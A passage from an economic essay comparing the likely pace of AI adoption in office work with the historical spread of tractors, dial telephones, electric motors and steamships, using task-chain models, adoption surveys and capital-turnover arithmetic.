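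The change to dial telephones was gradual nationally but often abrupt locally. Dial service reached 32% of the Bell System by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and the remaining exchanges took nearly four more decades to convert. But most of the cities in the data were small enough to change over all at once, so the national figures don't show how sudden the change was in each place.

In the smaller cities, these changes cut the number of operators by nearly half, while telephone companies hired more clerks and mechanics. Feigenbaum and Gross found in *Answering the Call of Automation* that later generations of young women were no less likely to have a job, because clerical and service work grew. But women who were operators when the machines arrived were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work a decade later.

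### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists described automation in terms of tasks long before chatbots. In 2003, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane distinguished routine tasks, which a computer can do by following rules, from tasks that nobody could reduce to rules. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later modelled production as a set of tasks, each of which a firm can give to a person or a machine. They describe a displacement effect, in which machines take over people's tasks, and a reinstatement effect, in which new tasks appear where people have the advantage. The reinstatement effect can be large. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that about 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940.

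Most models of this type treat tasks as independent, so a firm can decide about each one separately. The cornfield and the telephone exchange both violate that assumption. The economist Michael Kremer published an alternative in 1993, the O-ring theory, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In this theory, a product is good only if every step succeeds, so the steps' chances of success multiply. If nine steps out of ten are perfect and the tenth fails half the time, half the output is worthless. Only fixing the tenth step, which economists call a weak link or bottleneck, would reduce that waste.

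*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI and finds that a weak link does not always hold back the steps around it. In the paper's model, a worker can do a step by hand, or can instruct an AI system and check what it produces. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the worker needs 1/q attempts on average, so a step that takes t minutes to instruct and check takes t/q minutes in total. The AI system can also do several consecutive steps, in which case the worker checks only the final output, but the whole chain has to succeed.

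Their example has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | Chance of success | Expected time with AI, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is considered separately, the worker should do steps 1 and 2 and the AI system should do only step 3, for a total expected time of 25 + 6 + 4.4, or 35.4 units. But if the AI system does all three, the worker checks only the last step, which takes 4 units per attempt. The chain succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90, or about 0.26, so the expected time is 4/0.26, or about 15.6 units. The AI system ends up doing step 2, even though it usually fails at it, because stopping for a person to do that step would take longer than trying again.

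A tractor that destroyed the crop 70% of the time could not simply try again. An AI system doing office work can, but only if the final check reveals mistakes made earlier. Demirer and colleagues assume that it does, and that checking a long chain takes no more effort than checking its last step. They note that their result would still hold if each added step took modestly more effort to check. Errors that leave no trace are a harder problem. In the insurance office, a clerk may read a clear and polite settlement letter without realising that the AI system misread the policy two steps earlier. For work of that kind, the weak step is still a reason to keep a person in the middle of the process, although an office that measures only time spent may overlook it.

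The order of the steps also affects whether a firm uses AI. Demirer and colleagues consider two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. The firm delegates both of the easier steps if they are next to each other, but uses no AI if easier and harder steps alternate. Each easier step takes 8 units by hand, or 6 to check when AI does it, with a 70% chance of success. With AI, one such step alone takes 8.6 units, slightly more than by hand, while a chain of two takes 12.2, compared with 16 by hand.

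On the same figures, if both steps have the same success rate, delegating both becomes worthwhile once that rate passes about 61%, whereas delegating either one alone would require 75%. An AI system that improved from 60% to 62% would therefore take over both steps at once, after years of improvement that had changed nothing. The Farmall had a comparable effect on corn farms when it covered the operations that had kept the horses there. Economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb also find that several tasks tend to be automated at once, but for a different reason. In their model, workers move their time to the tasks that remain.

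### How many tasks AI does now

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues used O\*NET, an American database that divides more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. Human raters had judged 44% of the tasks to be exposed to AI, meaning that access to a language model could at least halve the time they take. Records of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, indicated that people were using AI for 13% of the tasks, or about three for every ten that were exposed.

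People tended to use AI for unbroken runs of tasks, as the theory predicts. When similar tasks appeared in different workflows, people were more likely to use AI for those whose neighbouring tasks also involved AI. Where exposed tasks were scattered, people used AI for fewer of them. O\*NET does not give the order in which people do their tasks, so the researchers had a language model propose one, which is an obvious weakness. They found similar runs in a catalogue of business processes whose order practitioners had recorded. But the data do not reliably show whether anyone checked each step's output, so they cannot confirm that the effort of checking produces the runs.

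The 13% figure counts tasks on a list without weighting them by time, so a task that fills half the working week counts as much as one that comes up once a month. It does not measure the share of workers in an occupation who use AI for a task. It may also be well below the present level, because it is based on usage data published in 2025 from a single company's product.

Later data from the same company suggest that people are delegating more of each task. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that the share of Claude conversations in which the user delegated a complete task, with little further discussion, rose from 27% in late 2024 to 39% in August 2025. Among businesses that connected Claude to their own software, the company classed 77% of uses as automation, compared with about half in the ordinary chatbot. These are shares of conversations,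 so they do not measure how much of any occupation's work has been delegated. The rise may reflect better models, users' growing trust in them, or a change in who was using Claude, and Appel and colleagues could not separate these causes.

Job counts are even less informative. Esposito and Zhang examined jobs gained and lost at American workplaces up to early 2026, and found no relationship between these changes and exposure to language models. Their model predicts almost no visible effect when adoption is gradual, but they acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on employment. Many tasks could therefore pass to AI before any statistic about whole jobs changed, just as four-fifths of the farms with tractors in 1940 still kept draft animals.

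### Rearranging a job

The tractor also took over its work one task at a time, so replacing tasks does not by itself set AI apart from earlier technologies. A narrower and more convincing distinction is that when a machine takes over some of a person's tasks, the employer can regroup the rest.

Suppose six clerks each spend 50 minutes of every hour reading claims and drafting letters, and 10 minutes on the telephone. If an AI system takes over the reading and drafting, the manager can give all the calls to one clerk and move or dismiss the other five. The corn farmer could not give one horse the remaining work of six, because he needed the whole team in the same few weeks. The tasks a technology does not take over should therefore limit savings from AI less than they limited savings from the tractor.

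How much weaker depends on the links between tasks. If the clerk on the telephone can answer customers only after reading their claims, separating the calls from the reading saves much less. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a broad job avoids handing work from one person to another, but the employer has to pay for someone with every skill it requires. AI can make the remaining tasks less demanding, which favors broad jobs, and can make work easier to pass on, which favors narrow ones. The model therefore does not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

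A sceptic could reply that this compares the wrong things, and that people also rearranged work around earlier machines. The clerk's job may be better compared to the whole farm, which did change. Olmstead and Rhode cite an early survey in North and South Dakota in which 44% of tractor buyers had taken on more land, 139 acres on average. By 1940, about a quarter of American farms had neither a tractor nor a draft animal, and many of them probably hired contractors to do the work. AT&T also rearranged work when it had customers do their own dialling.

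The reply is right about farms and telephone companies, but a clerk who no longer drafts letters can, unlike a farm horse, learn new work such as investigating fraud. This difference affects the pace of delegation in two opposite ways. Employers can benefit from AI before it covers a whole job, which should speed up delegation. But because people can move into new tasks, they may never be replaced entirely. In the terms Khosrowi uses for extrapolation, the bottleneck mechanism exists in both cases, but the strength of its effect differs. Forecasters can still learn from the farm case that the remaining tasks matter more than the percentage covered, but they should not assume that the delay will last the same length of time.

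### Counting tasks and counting horses

The other surviving difference concerns measurement. A logistic curve needs a share, x, and the tractor seems to provide an obvious one. In fact, Olmstead and Rhode's figures provide several:

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Farms with horses or mules | Tractors' share of farm horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6% | about 93% | 10.8% |
| 1930 | 13.5% | 79.9% | 40.0% |
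| 1940 | 23.1% | 71.5% | 64.8% |
| 1950 | 46.9% | 54.0% | 87.7% |
| 1959–60 | 72.3% | 30.6% | 96.6% |

Tractors passed the halfway mark in the mid-1930s if measured by horsepower, but just after 1950 if measured by the number of farms that had one. The choice of measure also changes the pace that a forecaster would apply to AI. If the odds had kept rising at their 1920–1940 rate, the climb from 10% to 90% would have taken about 32 years by horsepower and 42 years by farms.

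Still, everyone who counted the horses on a given farm would have got the same number, whereas tasks have no such natural unit. In one of Demirer and colleagues' illustrations, AI does step 2 of a seven-step workflow as a separate task and steps 4 to 6 as a chain. AI's share of this workflow depends on what is counted. AI is involved in four of the seven steps, or 57%. But the worker experiences the chain as a single task, so the job has five tasks, and AI is used in two of them, or 40%. Only steps 4 and 5 go ahead without anyone checking them, which is 29% of the steps.

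The list of tasks can also change. When a firm merges three steps into one request or adds a new duty, both the number of delegated tasks and the total number of tasks change. A rising percentage may therefore reflect new job descriptions as well as new behaviour. Demirer and colleagues add that researchers cannot learn from economy-wide statistics how firms arrange their work, so they have to measure it inside the workflow. An insurance office could do this by listing the steps in a claim once, keeping that list fixed, and recording each week who or what completes each step. This would give the office a consistent series, but one that could not be added to another office's series.

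## Does software remove the delay of replacing equipment?

Tractors took decades to replace horses, but an insurance office can subscribe to an AI system in an afternoon and run it on computers it already owns. If the pace of past substitutions depended on how long equipment lasted, it is a poor guide to how quickly AI software will be adopted.

Anthropic (2025), which sells AI systems, attributes the rapid adoption of AI partly to its use of existing digital infrastructure. Bick, Blandin and Deming similarly note in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) that early computer users had to buy expensive hardware and early internet users needed a modem and a contract, while anyone with a browser can use ChatGPT for little or nothing. According to *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), 80% of students at one elite college were using generative AI within two years. Computers took more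 than 20 years to reach that level among working-age Americans, and the internet took about 15. However, students are an easy case because each can decide alone and has no customers to worry about.

### How equipment life limits the pace

Suppose that from today every buyer chooses the new technology. If owners scrap equipment at a constant rate, its mean life is L years and the total amount in use stays the same, then after t years the new technology's share of the stock is

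s(t) = 1 − exp(−t/L)

With a mean life of 15 years, the new technology takes 10.4 years to reach half of the stock and 34.5 years to reach 90%. With a mean life of one year, it takes 0.7 and 2.3 years. Real substitutions are slower still, because buyers don't all switch on the same day. If a share x of purchases goes to the new technology, the stock follows at the rate

ds/dt = (x − s)/L

so a forecaster who looks only at the stock will always be behind the buyers.

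The very long tail comes partly from the assumption that old and new machines are equally likely to be scrapped. If every machine lasted exactly 15 years and their ages were evenly spread, the new technology would reach half of the stock in 7.5 years and 90% in 13.5. Owners seldom have good reason to scrap a working machine early. They have already paid for it, so a replacement would have to cost less to buy and run than the old machine costs to run.

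### Fewer foals

Olmstead and Rhode applied this reasoning to farm horses, which they treated as capital that breeders produced and that wore out. They divided the price of a grown horse by the cost of rearing one. They were tempted to call this ratio "Dobbin's q", after Tobin's q, the ratio of an asset's market price to the cost of reproducing it. When the ratio is below one, a farmer who wants another horse would do better to buy a grown one than to raise a foal.

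Breeders responded quickly. A lasting 10% fall in the ratio reduced the number of foals per horse by about 7% to 9%. In the six states for which Olmstead and Rhode charted licensed breeding males, the numbers by the mid-1920s were typically less than a third of their level a decade earlier. In 1931, the Department of Agriculture warned that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million foals needed each year to maintain the number of horses and mules.

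By the mid-1920s, horses and mules made up only 15% to 30% of the new power that farmers invested in, but they still supplied 60% of farm horsepower in 1930. The two figures use different measures of tractor power, though Olmstead and Rhode say a common measure would not change the pattern. The animals' average age rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935. In 1925 the number of work animals was still only slightly below its peak, although breeders had already given up on them.

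The durability of horses also slowed the switch to tractors, because horses became cheaper as demand for them fell. By 1925, a grown horse cost less than half as much in real terms as in 1915. Lower prices for both horses and feed helped horses compete, especially in the South, which was slow to adopt tractors. Caterpillar dealers in California shipped horses taken as trade-ins to southern buyers to keep them off the local market.

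In an office, the nearest equivalent of breeding is hiring. A manager who expects an AI system to handle most claims in five years may keep every experienced clerk but stop hiring trainees. Esposito and Zhang cite figures for August 2026 from a tracker by Revelio Labs, a workforce-data company, which show a relative fall in employment in the occupations most exposed to AI of 20% for the youngest workers and 7% for workers of all ages. One would expect this pattern if employers were changing whom they hire before changing whom they keep. It doesn't prove that AI is the cause, and Danish administrative records showed no effect larger than 2% on earnings or hours two years after adoption.

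Horses therefore show how far the stock in use can lag behind a decision to replace it, but not that their long lives were the only reason for the delay. Olmstead and Rhode attribute most of the long overlap between horses and tractors to the jobs that early tractors couldn't do.

### Electric motors in steam-powered factories

Factory electrification is a better test because the new equipment was available long before most factories made good use of it. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a shaft that ran beneath the ceiling, and leather belts carried power to each machine. The machines had to stand near the shaft regardless of the order of the work, and the whole shaft turned even when only a few machines were in use.

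The historian Warren Devine described in 1983 how electricity entered these buildings. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left the shafts and belts as they were. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Finally they put a motor on every machine, which made the shafts unnecessary. A factory could arrange its machines in the order of the work, expand one department without stopping the others, and move into a lighter building on a single floor only after that last change.

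In 1990 the economist Paul David used the slow electrification of American factories to explain why computers had not yet done much for productivity. Edison opened his Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882, but American factories did not get half of their mechanical power from electric motors until around 1920. Esposito and Zhang measure from a later date, the opening of the power line from Niagara Falls in 1896, and find that motors still supplied only a tenth of factory power eight years later. The large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, once engineers and managers had learned to design factories around the motor.

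Old equipment also slowed the switch to electricity. David pointed out that owners had little reason to abandon factories that still worked, even if those factories suited steam better than electricity. Motors were easy to buy, but factory buildings lasted for decades, and much of the redesign had to wait until somebody needed a new building. Reorganisation was therefore slow partly because capital was replaced slowly.

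An insurance office also has a layout: which clerk sees a claim first, which database holds the policy, and who must sign off above a certain sum. An AI system that drafts letters within this arrangement is like the large motor turning the old shaft. With software, the office can change the arrangement without waiting for a building to wear out, but it also loses an occasion to change it. A failing roof forced a factory owner to decide what to build next, but a claims procedure never wears out, so an office can keep it for decades without anyone choosing to.

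### Generative AI, the computer and the internet

Comparisons with the computer and the internet are more direct, because American surveys have asked workers nearly the same question about all three technologies. In 1984 the Census Bureau began asking employed adults whether they used a computer for their job, and Bick and colleagues copied that wording for generative AI. The share using generative AI for work rose from 33% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45% in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes from their survey.

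To compare the technologies at the same age, researchers have to choose a start date for each. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* uses the first mass-market version: the IBM PC in August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022. Esposito and Zhang use the first usable product, which they date to 1977 for personal computers and to 2019 for generative AI, when OpenAI released its GPT-2 model. The table uses their historical figures for the share of employed adults using each technology at work.

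| Clock starts with | Generative AI | Computer | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mass-market version | 45% after 3½ years | 25% after 3 years, 46% after 12 | 26% after 5 years, 42% after 6 |
| First usable product | 45% after 7 years | 25% after 7 years, 46% after 16 | 42% after 6 years |

Adoption of generative AI is ahead of the computer's with either set of starting dates. It is well ahead of the internet's with the first set, but only about level with it with the second, which counts AI from GPT-2 and the computer from the first personal computers. The second set is harder to defend, because GPT-2 was a research model that few people outside the field ever used, while the first personal computers were products that people bought. The second set also moves the starting dates of AI and the computer back by several years but leaves the internet's at 1995, although universities had been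 using the internet long before that.

Comparing growth rates avoids having to choose a start date for each technology. Generative AI took seven quarters to rise from 33% to 45% of workers. If computer use rose evenly between surveys, it took about five years to cover the same range, so AI has been spreading roughly three times as fast. Internet use grew faster than AI between 2000 and 2001, from 26% to 42%, then stayed at 42% until 2003. A 16-point jump in one year is large enough to suggest that the two surveys may not have measured quite the same thing.

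The early AI figures are uncertain as well. The working paper version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick and colleagues, put use at work at about 27% in 2024 and concluded that AI had spread as fast as the personal computer. The version published in *Management Science* has higher figures and concludes that AI has spread faster. Surveys also disagree about the trend. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, one recent survey found that use at work had fallen, while two others found that it was still rising towards 50%.

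### A user is not an hour of work

The share of workers who use AI doesn't show how much they use it, since a canteen worker who asks a chatbot for one recipe a month counts as a user just as a programmer who uses AI all day does. The choice of measure matters as much as it did for tractors, whose share of horsepower was far higher than the share of farms that owned one. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* But AI assisted only 6.3% of all working hours, up from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024, and workers thought it had saved them 2.2% of their hours.

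The claim that AI has spread faster than the computer is about how many people have started using each. Nobody asked workers in 1984 how many hours they used a computer at work. A typist who had just received a word processor probably used it for most of the day, so the computer could well be ahead of AI in hours of use.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of American firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted AI in some form. All three figures can be right, partly because firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but employ only about 27% of workers, and large firms are the most likely to use AI. Executives and workers may also mean different things when they say that a firm uses AI.

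The Census Bureau also changed the question in its firm survey in November 2025. It had previously asked firms whether they used AI in producing goods or services, and the share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10% in October 2025. It then began asking about use in any business function, and the share was immediately 17%. A chart that joins the two series therefore shows a jump that comes from the new question, not from firms adopting AI. On the new question, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a range of 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026, and Esposito and Zhang give 24% for October 2026. They compare that figure with the 25% of workers who used computers in 1984, but a share of firms is not comparable to a share of workers.

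### What else slows adoption

By a rough estimate from these figures, AI is so far spreading two or three times as fast as the tractor did. If equipment life alone set the pace, cutting it from 15 years to one would make a substitution 15 times as fast. Under the logistic equation, the share of workers using AI would take about 15 years to go from 10% to 90% at the rate of the past seven quarters, compared with 42 years for the share of farms with a tractor at its 1920–1940 rate. The share of working hours that AI assists would take about 17 years, compared with 32 for tractors' share of horsepower.

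Seven quarters are too few for a forecast, and AI can do very little in some jobs, which limits how widely it can be used. But the gap between two or three and 15 is too wide to ignore. Either replacing equipment was never the main cause of delay, or other delays have taken its place with AI.

The best evidence on those delays comes from the same survey team's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Equitable Growth, 2026), which reports on nearly 14,000 workers who said which of the main tasks in their occupation they performed and which ones AI helped with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3% of tasks had an adoption rate above 50%, and none was above 70%. Even where AI is plainly useful for a task, many of the people who do that task don't use it.

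Differences in equipment can hardly explain this, since most of them presumably have similar computers. Experience seems to explain more. People who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, and people whose jobs made them likely to use AI also used it more at home. The researchers take this as evidence that learning to use AI takes effort and that skills carry over from one use to another. Rules also matter. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants used AI, although a common measure of what the technology can do predicted 61%. The researchers note that occupations that center on sensitive records use AI much less than predicted, and that privacy rules and the consequences of errors matter a great deal in some tasks.

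### Can AI speed up its own adoption?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base a general argument on delays of this kind in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan's slides divide the process into stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Individuals start using the products, and finally organisations adapt their work to them. Benchmark scores measure progress only at the first stage. The later stages depend on people changing their habits, contracts and rules, so "adoption happens at human speed". A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, adds that more Nvidia chips can't speed up that process.

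The slides support this by contrasting the 40% of American adults who used generative AI with the only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours it accounted for. The FRED Blog's figure for working hours, 6.3%, is already well above that range. That share is still small enough for the contrast to hold, but hours are now growing almost as fast as users when both shares are converted to odds. We would not expect this if people were trying AI and then no longer using it.

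Forecasters disagree sharply about how much this delay will matter. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat the speed of diffusion as one of three main points of disagreement, along with the limits of current methods and the speed at which capabilities grow. They cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap implies that respondents expect very slow adoption, but it may also reflect the wording of the questions, which can move such answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

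The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI can do some of the work needed to adopt it, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory's layout. An AI system can read an insurer's procedures, write the code that connects it to the claims database, convert old records and answer clerks' questions about how to use it. If adaptation is slow because this work is tedious and expensive, better systems should speed it up, and the electrification of factories would then be a poor guide to AI adoption.

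The reply is strong for technical work and much weaker for anything that needs consent or time. An AI system can draft a new procedure in a minute, but the regulator, the staff and the firm's own lawyers still have to accept it. Some evidence also takes time to arrive, however fast the system works. If customers have two years to dispute a settlement, the office cannot know until then how many of the system's settlements will be successfully disputed. Managers could decide not to wait, and competition may push them to, but they would be accepting more risk without learning any faster.

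New firms can avoid this problem because they have no old procedures to replace. A new insurer can design its office around AI from the start, much as a new factory could be designed around electric motors. Esposito and Zhang find that new firms were an important but slow route to change in the computing era. American firms that first hired staff in 1978 or later had 42% of all payroll employment by 1998. If the older firms are treated as equipment and their share of employment as the old stock, the turnover formula gives them a mean life of nearly 40 years, more than twice the 15 years used above for a machine. The comparison is crude, since much of the change came from growth rather than replacement. Still, if established organisations couldn't adapt and society had to wait for new ones, that wait would be longer than the equipment delay that software removed.

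That wait may be shorter with AI. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies in which firm creation rose by 10% to 20% in the industries where AI is most useful to founders. But payroll data have so far shown no matching rise in jobs.

A simpler explanation for slow adoption is that AI is not yet good enough at much of the work. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* argues that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it tends to resemble the complicated work that professionals do. On this view, some of what looks like habit is a sensible refusal to use a tool that makes too many mistakes, and that refusal could disappear quickly as the systems improve. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, similarly objects that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. The adoption figures cannot show how much of the delay is due to habit, because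 a clerk who distrusts AI out of habit gives the same survey answer as one who distrusts it for good reason.

### The equipment that AI does need

Software runs on machines, and AI needs many of them. According to TechInformed, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent $412 billion on capital investment in 2025, about 1.31% of American GDP. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion that year, 77% more than in 2025. Some of this money goes to warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, but the total suggests that the spread of AI still depends on physical investment.

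AI differs from the tractor in who owns the equipment and what it replaces. Each farmer had to buy a tractor and dispose of a team of horses. An insurance office rents a little time on chips in somebody else's data centre, and a hospital can use the same chips an hour later. Most of these chips add to the existing stock, so companies can install them without waiting for older equipment to wear out. The capital-turnover formula therefore does not describe the limit here, which is how fast companies can add capacity. That depends on the supply of chips, the time it takes to put up buildings, and connections to an electricity grid whose power stations and lines take years to build.

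The amount of work AI can do at any moment is roughly the available computing capacity multiplied by the work each unit of computing can do. If capacity grows by half in a year and each unit does twice as much, AI can do three times as much work. The increase is smaller if systems also use more computing for each task, because they work for longer or make several attempts.

Most users would notice a shortage as a higher price or a tighter limit on use. Esposito and Zhang show how this would affect delegation. In their model, a firm gives AI a task that takes a person one hour if

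p·k/γ + w·v ≤ w

Here w is the hourly wage, v is the time a person spends checking and correcting the result, k is the amount of computing the task needs, γ is the efficiency of that computing and p is its price. Suppose the clerk earns $30 an hour and checking takes 12 minutes, or $6. The office will use AI if the computing costs no more than $24. If competition from AI pushed the clerk's wage down to $20, the limit would fall to $16. Cheaper labour would slow delegation for the same reason that cheap horses slowed the adoption of tractors.

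In the simulation, the benefit depends on how easily companies can add computing capacity. After 15 years, consumption is 8.0% higher if the supply of computing responds strongly to price, but only 5.7% higher if it responds weakly. Both percentages depend on the model's assumptions about how much AI improves, so only the comparison between them is informative. The comparison suggests that scarce computing would reduce the gains by more than a quarter but would not stop delegation.

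A delay caused by shared equipment would also appear less smoothly in the data. Horses aged separately on several million farms, so the national figures changed smoothly. When data centres are full, every office that rents from them reaches the same limit in the same month, and when a large new one opens, the limit can ease for all of them at once.

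## What changes when the technology improves while it spreads?

AI systems improve while people are adopting them, and a logistic curve of adoption does not account for changes in the technology. Many earlier technologies also improved for decades as they spread, so improvement during adoption does not by itself make their adoption curves a poor guide to AI. Tractors were of little use to corn farmers before the Farmall, as was steam to shipowners on long voyages until engineers built better engines.

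### Steamships took the short routes first

Unlike a sailing ship, a steamship has to carry coal, and the longer the voyage, the less room the coal leaves for paying cargo. In a chapter of Fischer and Panting's *Change and Adaptation in Maritime History* (1985), the economic historian C. Knick Harley calculated that steamships in the mid-1850s carried cargo for about £138 per million ton-miles on a 500-mile voyage, but for £183 on a 10,000-mile voyage. Sailing ships, by contrast, were cheaper per mile on long voyages than on short ones.

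Marine engines of the late 1850s burned about 5 pounds of coal an hour for each horsepower. That fell to about 3.5 pounds by the mid-1860s, then to 2.1 with compound engines, which expanded the steam in two stages, and to 1.5 by 1890. As the engines needed less coal, steam became competitive on one route after another.

| Approximate date | Bulk trade in which steam could compete | Distance in miles |
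|---|---|---|
| 1855 | Northern Europe | 500 |
| 1865 | Mediterranean fruit and cotton | up to 3,000 |
| 1875 | New Orleans cotton | 5,000 |
| 1880 | Calcutta, through the Suez Canal | 8,200 |
| 1895 | Grain and ore from the west coast of America | 13,500 |

The Suez Canal, along with better engines, helped steamships replace sailing ships. It opened at the end of 1869, cut the voyage from Britain to Bombay from about 11,500 miles to 6,200, and was useless to sailing ships. According to Harley, the canal gave ordinary steamers a route twice as long as their previous limit, which made fuel savings more valuable and led owners to adopt the compound engine almost universally. *Coal and Canvas* (Kaukiainen, 2004) adds that the timing differed widely between trades, and that the gains from steam depended above all on each country's wages and cost of capital.

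Sailing ships improved too. Between 1873 and 1890, freight rates for grain carried under sail from San Francisco fell by 4.3% a year, compared with 5.7% for steamers from Bombay. Historians of technology often attribute these improvements to competition from steam, and they call any such response by an old technology the "sailing-ship effect". *Leader follower dynamics in real historical time* found that the performance of one type of ship followed that of the other in the later nineteenth century, which gives the idea some support.

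However, much of the fall in sailing costs had other causes. Harley attributes the largest part to cheaper ships, which owed much to cheaper iron and better metalworking. Labour-saving rigging and wire rope also reduced crews by a fifth. Wooden shipbuilders in Maine survived partly by accepting wages that were about the same in 1880 as in 1850, while wages elsewhere in the United States rose by about half. Clerks who compete with an AI system might also keep their work for a while by accepting low pay.

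### Why buyers wait for something better

In a 1976 essay, republished as *On technological expectations* (1983), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued that buyers consider what a technology will soon become as well as what it is now, and that these expectations are an important influence on when firms adopt it. David describes a seemingly paradoxical consequence in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*: the promise of faster innovation can delay adoption, because a firm that buys early expects its purchase to become obsolete sooner.

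For example, suppose a machine costs $100,000 and saves its owner $20,000 a year. Everyone expects next year's model to cost the same and save $35,000 a year. Over ten years, ignoring interest and resale value, the owner has three choices:

- Buying now and keeping the machine gains 10 × 20,000 − 100,000, or $100,000.
- Buying now and replacing it next year gains 20,000 + 9 × 35,000 − 200,000, or $135,000.
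- Waiting a year and buying the better model gains 9 × 35,000 − 100,000, or $215,000.

The owner should wait, even though today's machine would pay for itself twice over.

Steelmakers may have reasoned this way about the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, reports that engineers developed it in 1949, but no major American producer adopted it until 1964. It accounted for 12.2% of American steel capacity in 1968 and 80% by 1980. Ulrich Doraszelski, a theorist in Hoppe's survey, suggests that producers were waiting until the furnace was sufficiently advanced. He also shows that firms still have some reason to wait even when they can switch technologies several times. Weiss (1994) provides more direct evidence in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, which tested a model of firms that expect the best current technology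 to improve and found support for Rosenberg's argument.

### Upgrades that arrive by themselves

A better tractor helped only the farmers who bought it. According to Gross's production figures, the four largest makers built about 759,000 tractors of the old fixed-wheel type between 1925 and 1930, and 146,000 general-purpose ones. Five in six of the new tractors were therefore poorly suited to weeding corn, and their owners could not convert them into general-purpose models like the Farmall. Manufacturers added rubber tyres in 1932 and a better way of attaching implements in 1938, but these improvements mostly benefited later buyers.

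An office that subscribes to an AI system often gets improvements without buying anything new, because the company that runs the system replaces the underlying model. Suppose the machine in the example were a subscription costing $10,000 a year, with next year's improvement included. Starting now would gain the office $10,000 in the first year and $25,000 in each of the next nine, or $235,000 in total. Waiting a year would gain it $225,000. Rosenberg's reason to wait no longer applies, because starting early does not commit the office to an inferior product.

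This difference from the tractor is real but easy to exaggerate. Some AI companies let business customers stay on a fixed version, and an insurer may prefer to do so until its staff have tested the new one. An upgrade can also make a system worse at a task it used to do well. Customers like these still have to decide whether to accept each upgrade, although that is a much smaller decision than buying a tractor.

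The larger exception is the cost of reorganising work around the system, which a subscription does not cover. Suppose the office could redesign its claims procedure at a cost of F, which would save s a month. In T months, a better model will make that design obsolete, and the office will have to pay for another. Redesigning now instead of waiting for that model is worthwhile only if

s·T > F

If the redesign costs $120,000 and saves $10,000 a month, it has to last more than a year to more than pay for itself. Faster improvement shortens T, the time the redesign lasts, so it can make AI more attractive to use but less attractive to reorganise around. Rosenberg's argument still applies to the decision to redesign work around AI, but not to the decision to subscribe.

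Managers have two good reasons not to wait too long. First, some parts of a redesign, such as cleaning up old claims records or writing down rules that only experienced clerks know, remain useful when the model is replaced, so F should include only the work that the office would have to repeat. Second, if models keep improving at the same speed, a manager who waits will face the same calculation next year and may never reorganise.

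Competition could speed up adoption or delay it. Hoppe describes models in which firms adopt early to get ahead of their rivals, and others in which each firm waits to learn from someone else's experience. For example, an insurer that expects its rival to publish useful lessons from a failure has good reason to let the rival adopt first.

The evidence that firms are delaying redesign is indirect. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites a McKinsey survey from that year in which 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. We would expect this result if most firms had added AI to their old procedures, as factory owners once attached an electric motor to the old shaft. But the figure doesn't show whether managers are waiting for better models, have tried to reorganise and failed, or think the current models aren't good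 enough. Only a survey that asked about their expectations could separate these explanations.

### How fast is AI improving?

The best-known measure comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page where the research organisation METR publishes its tests of new systems. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. For example, a system with a two-hour horizon is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, although it may finish them much faster.

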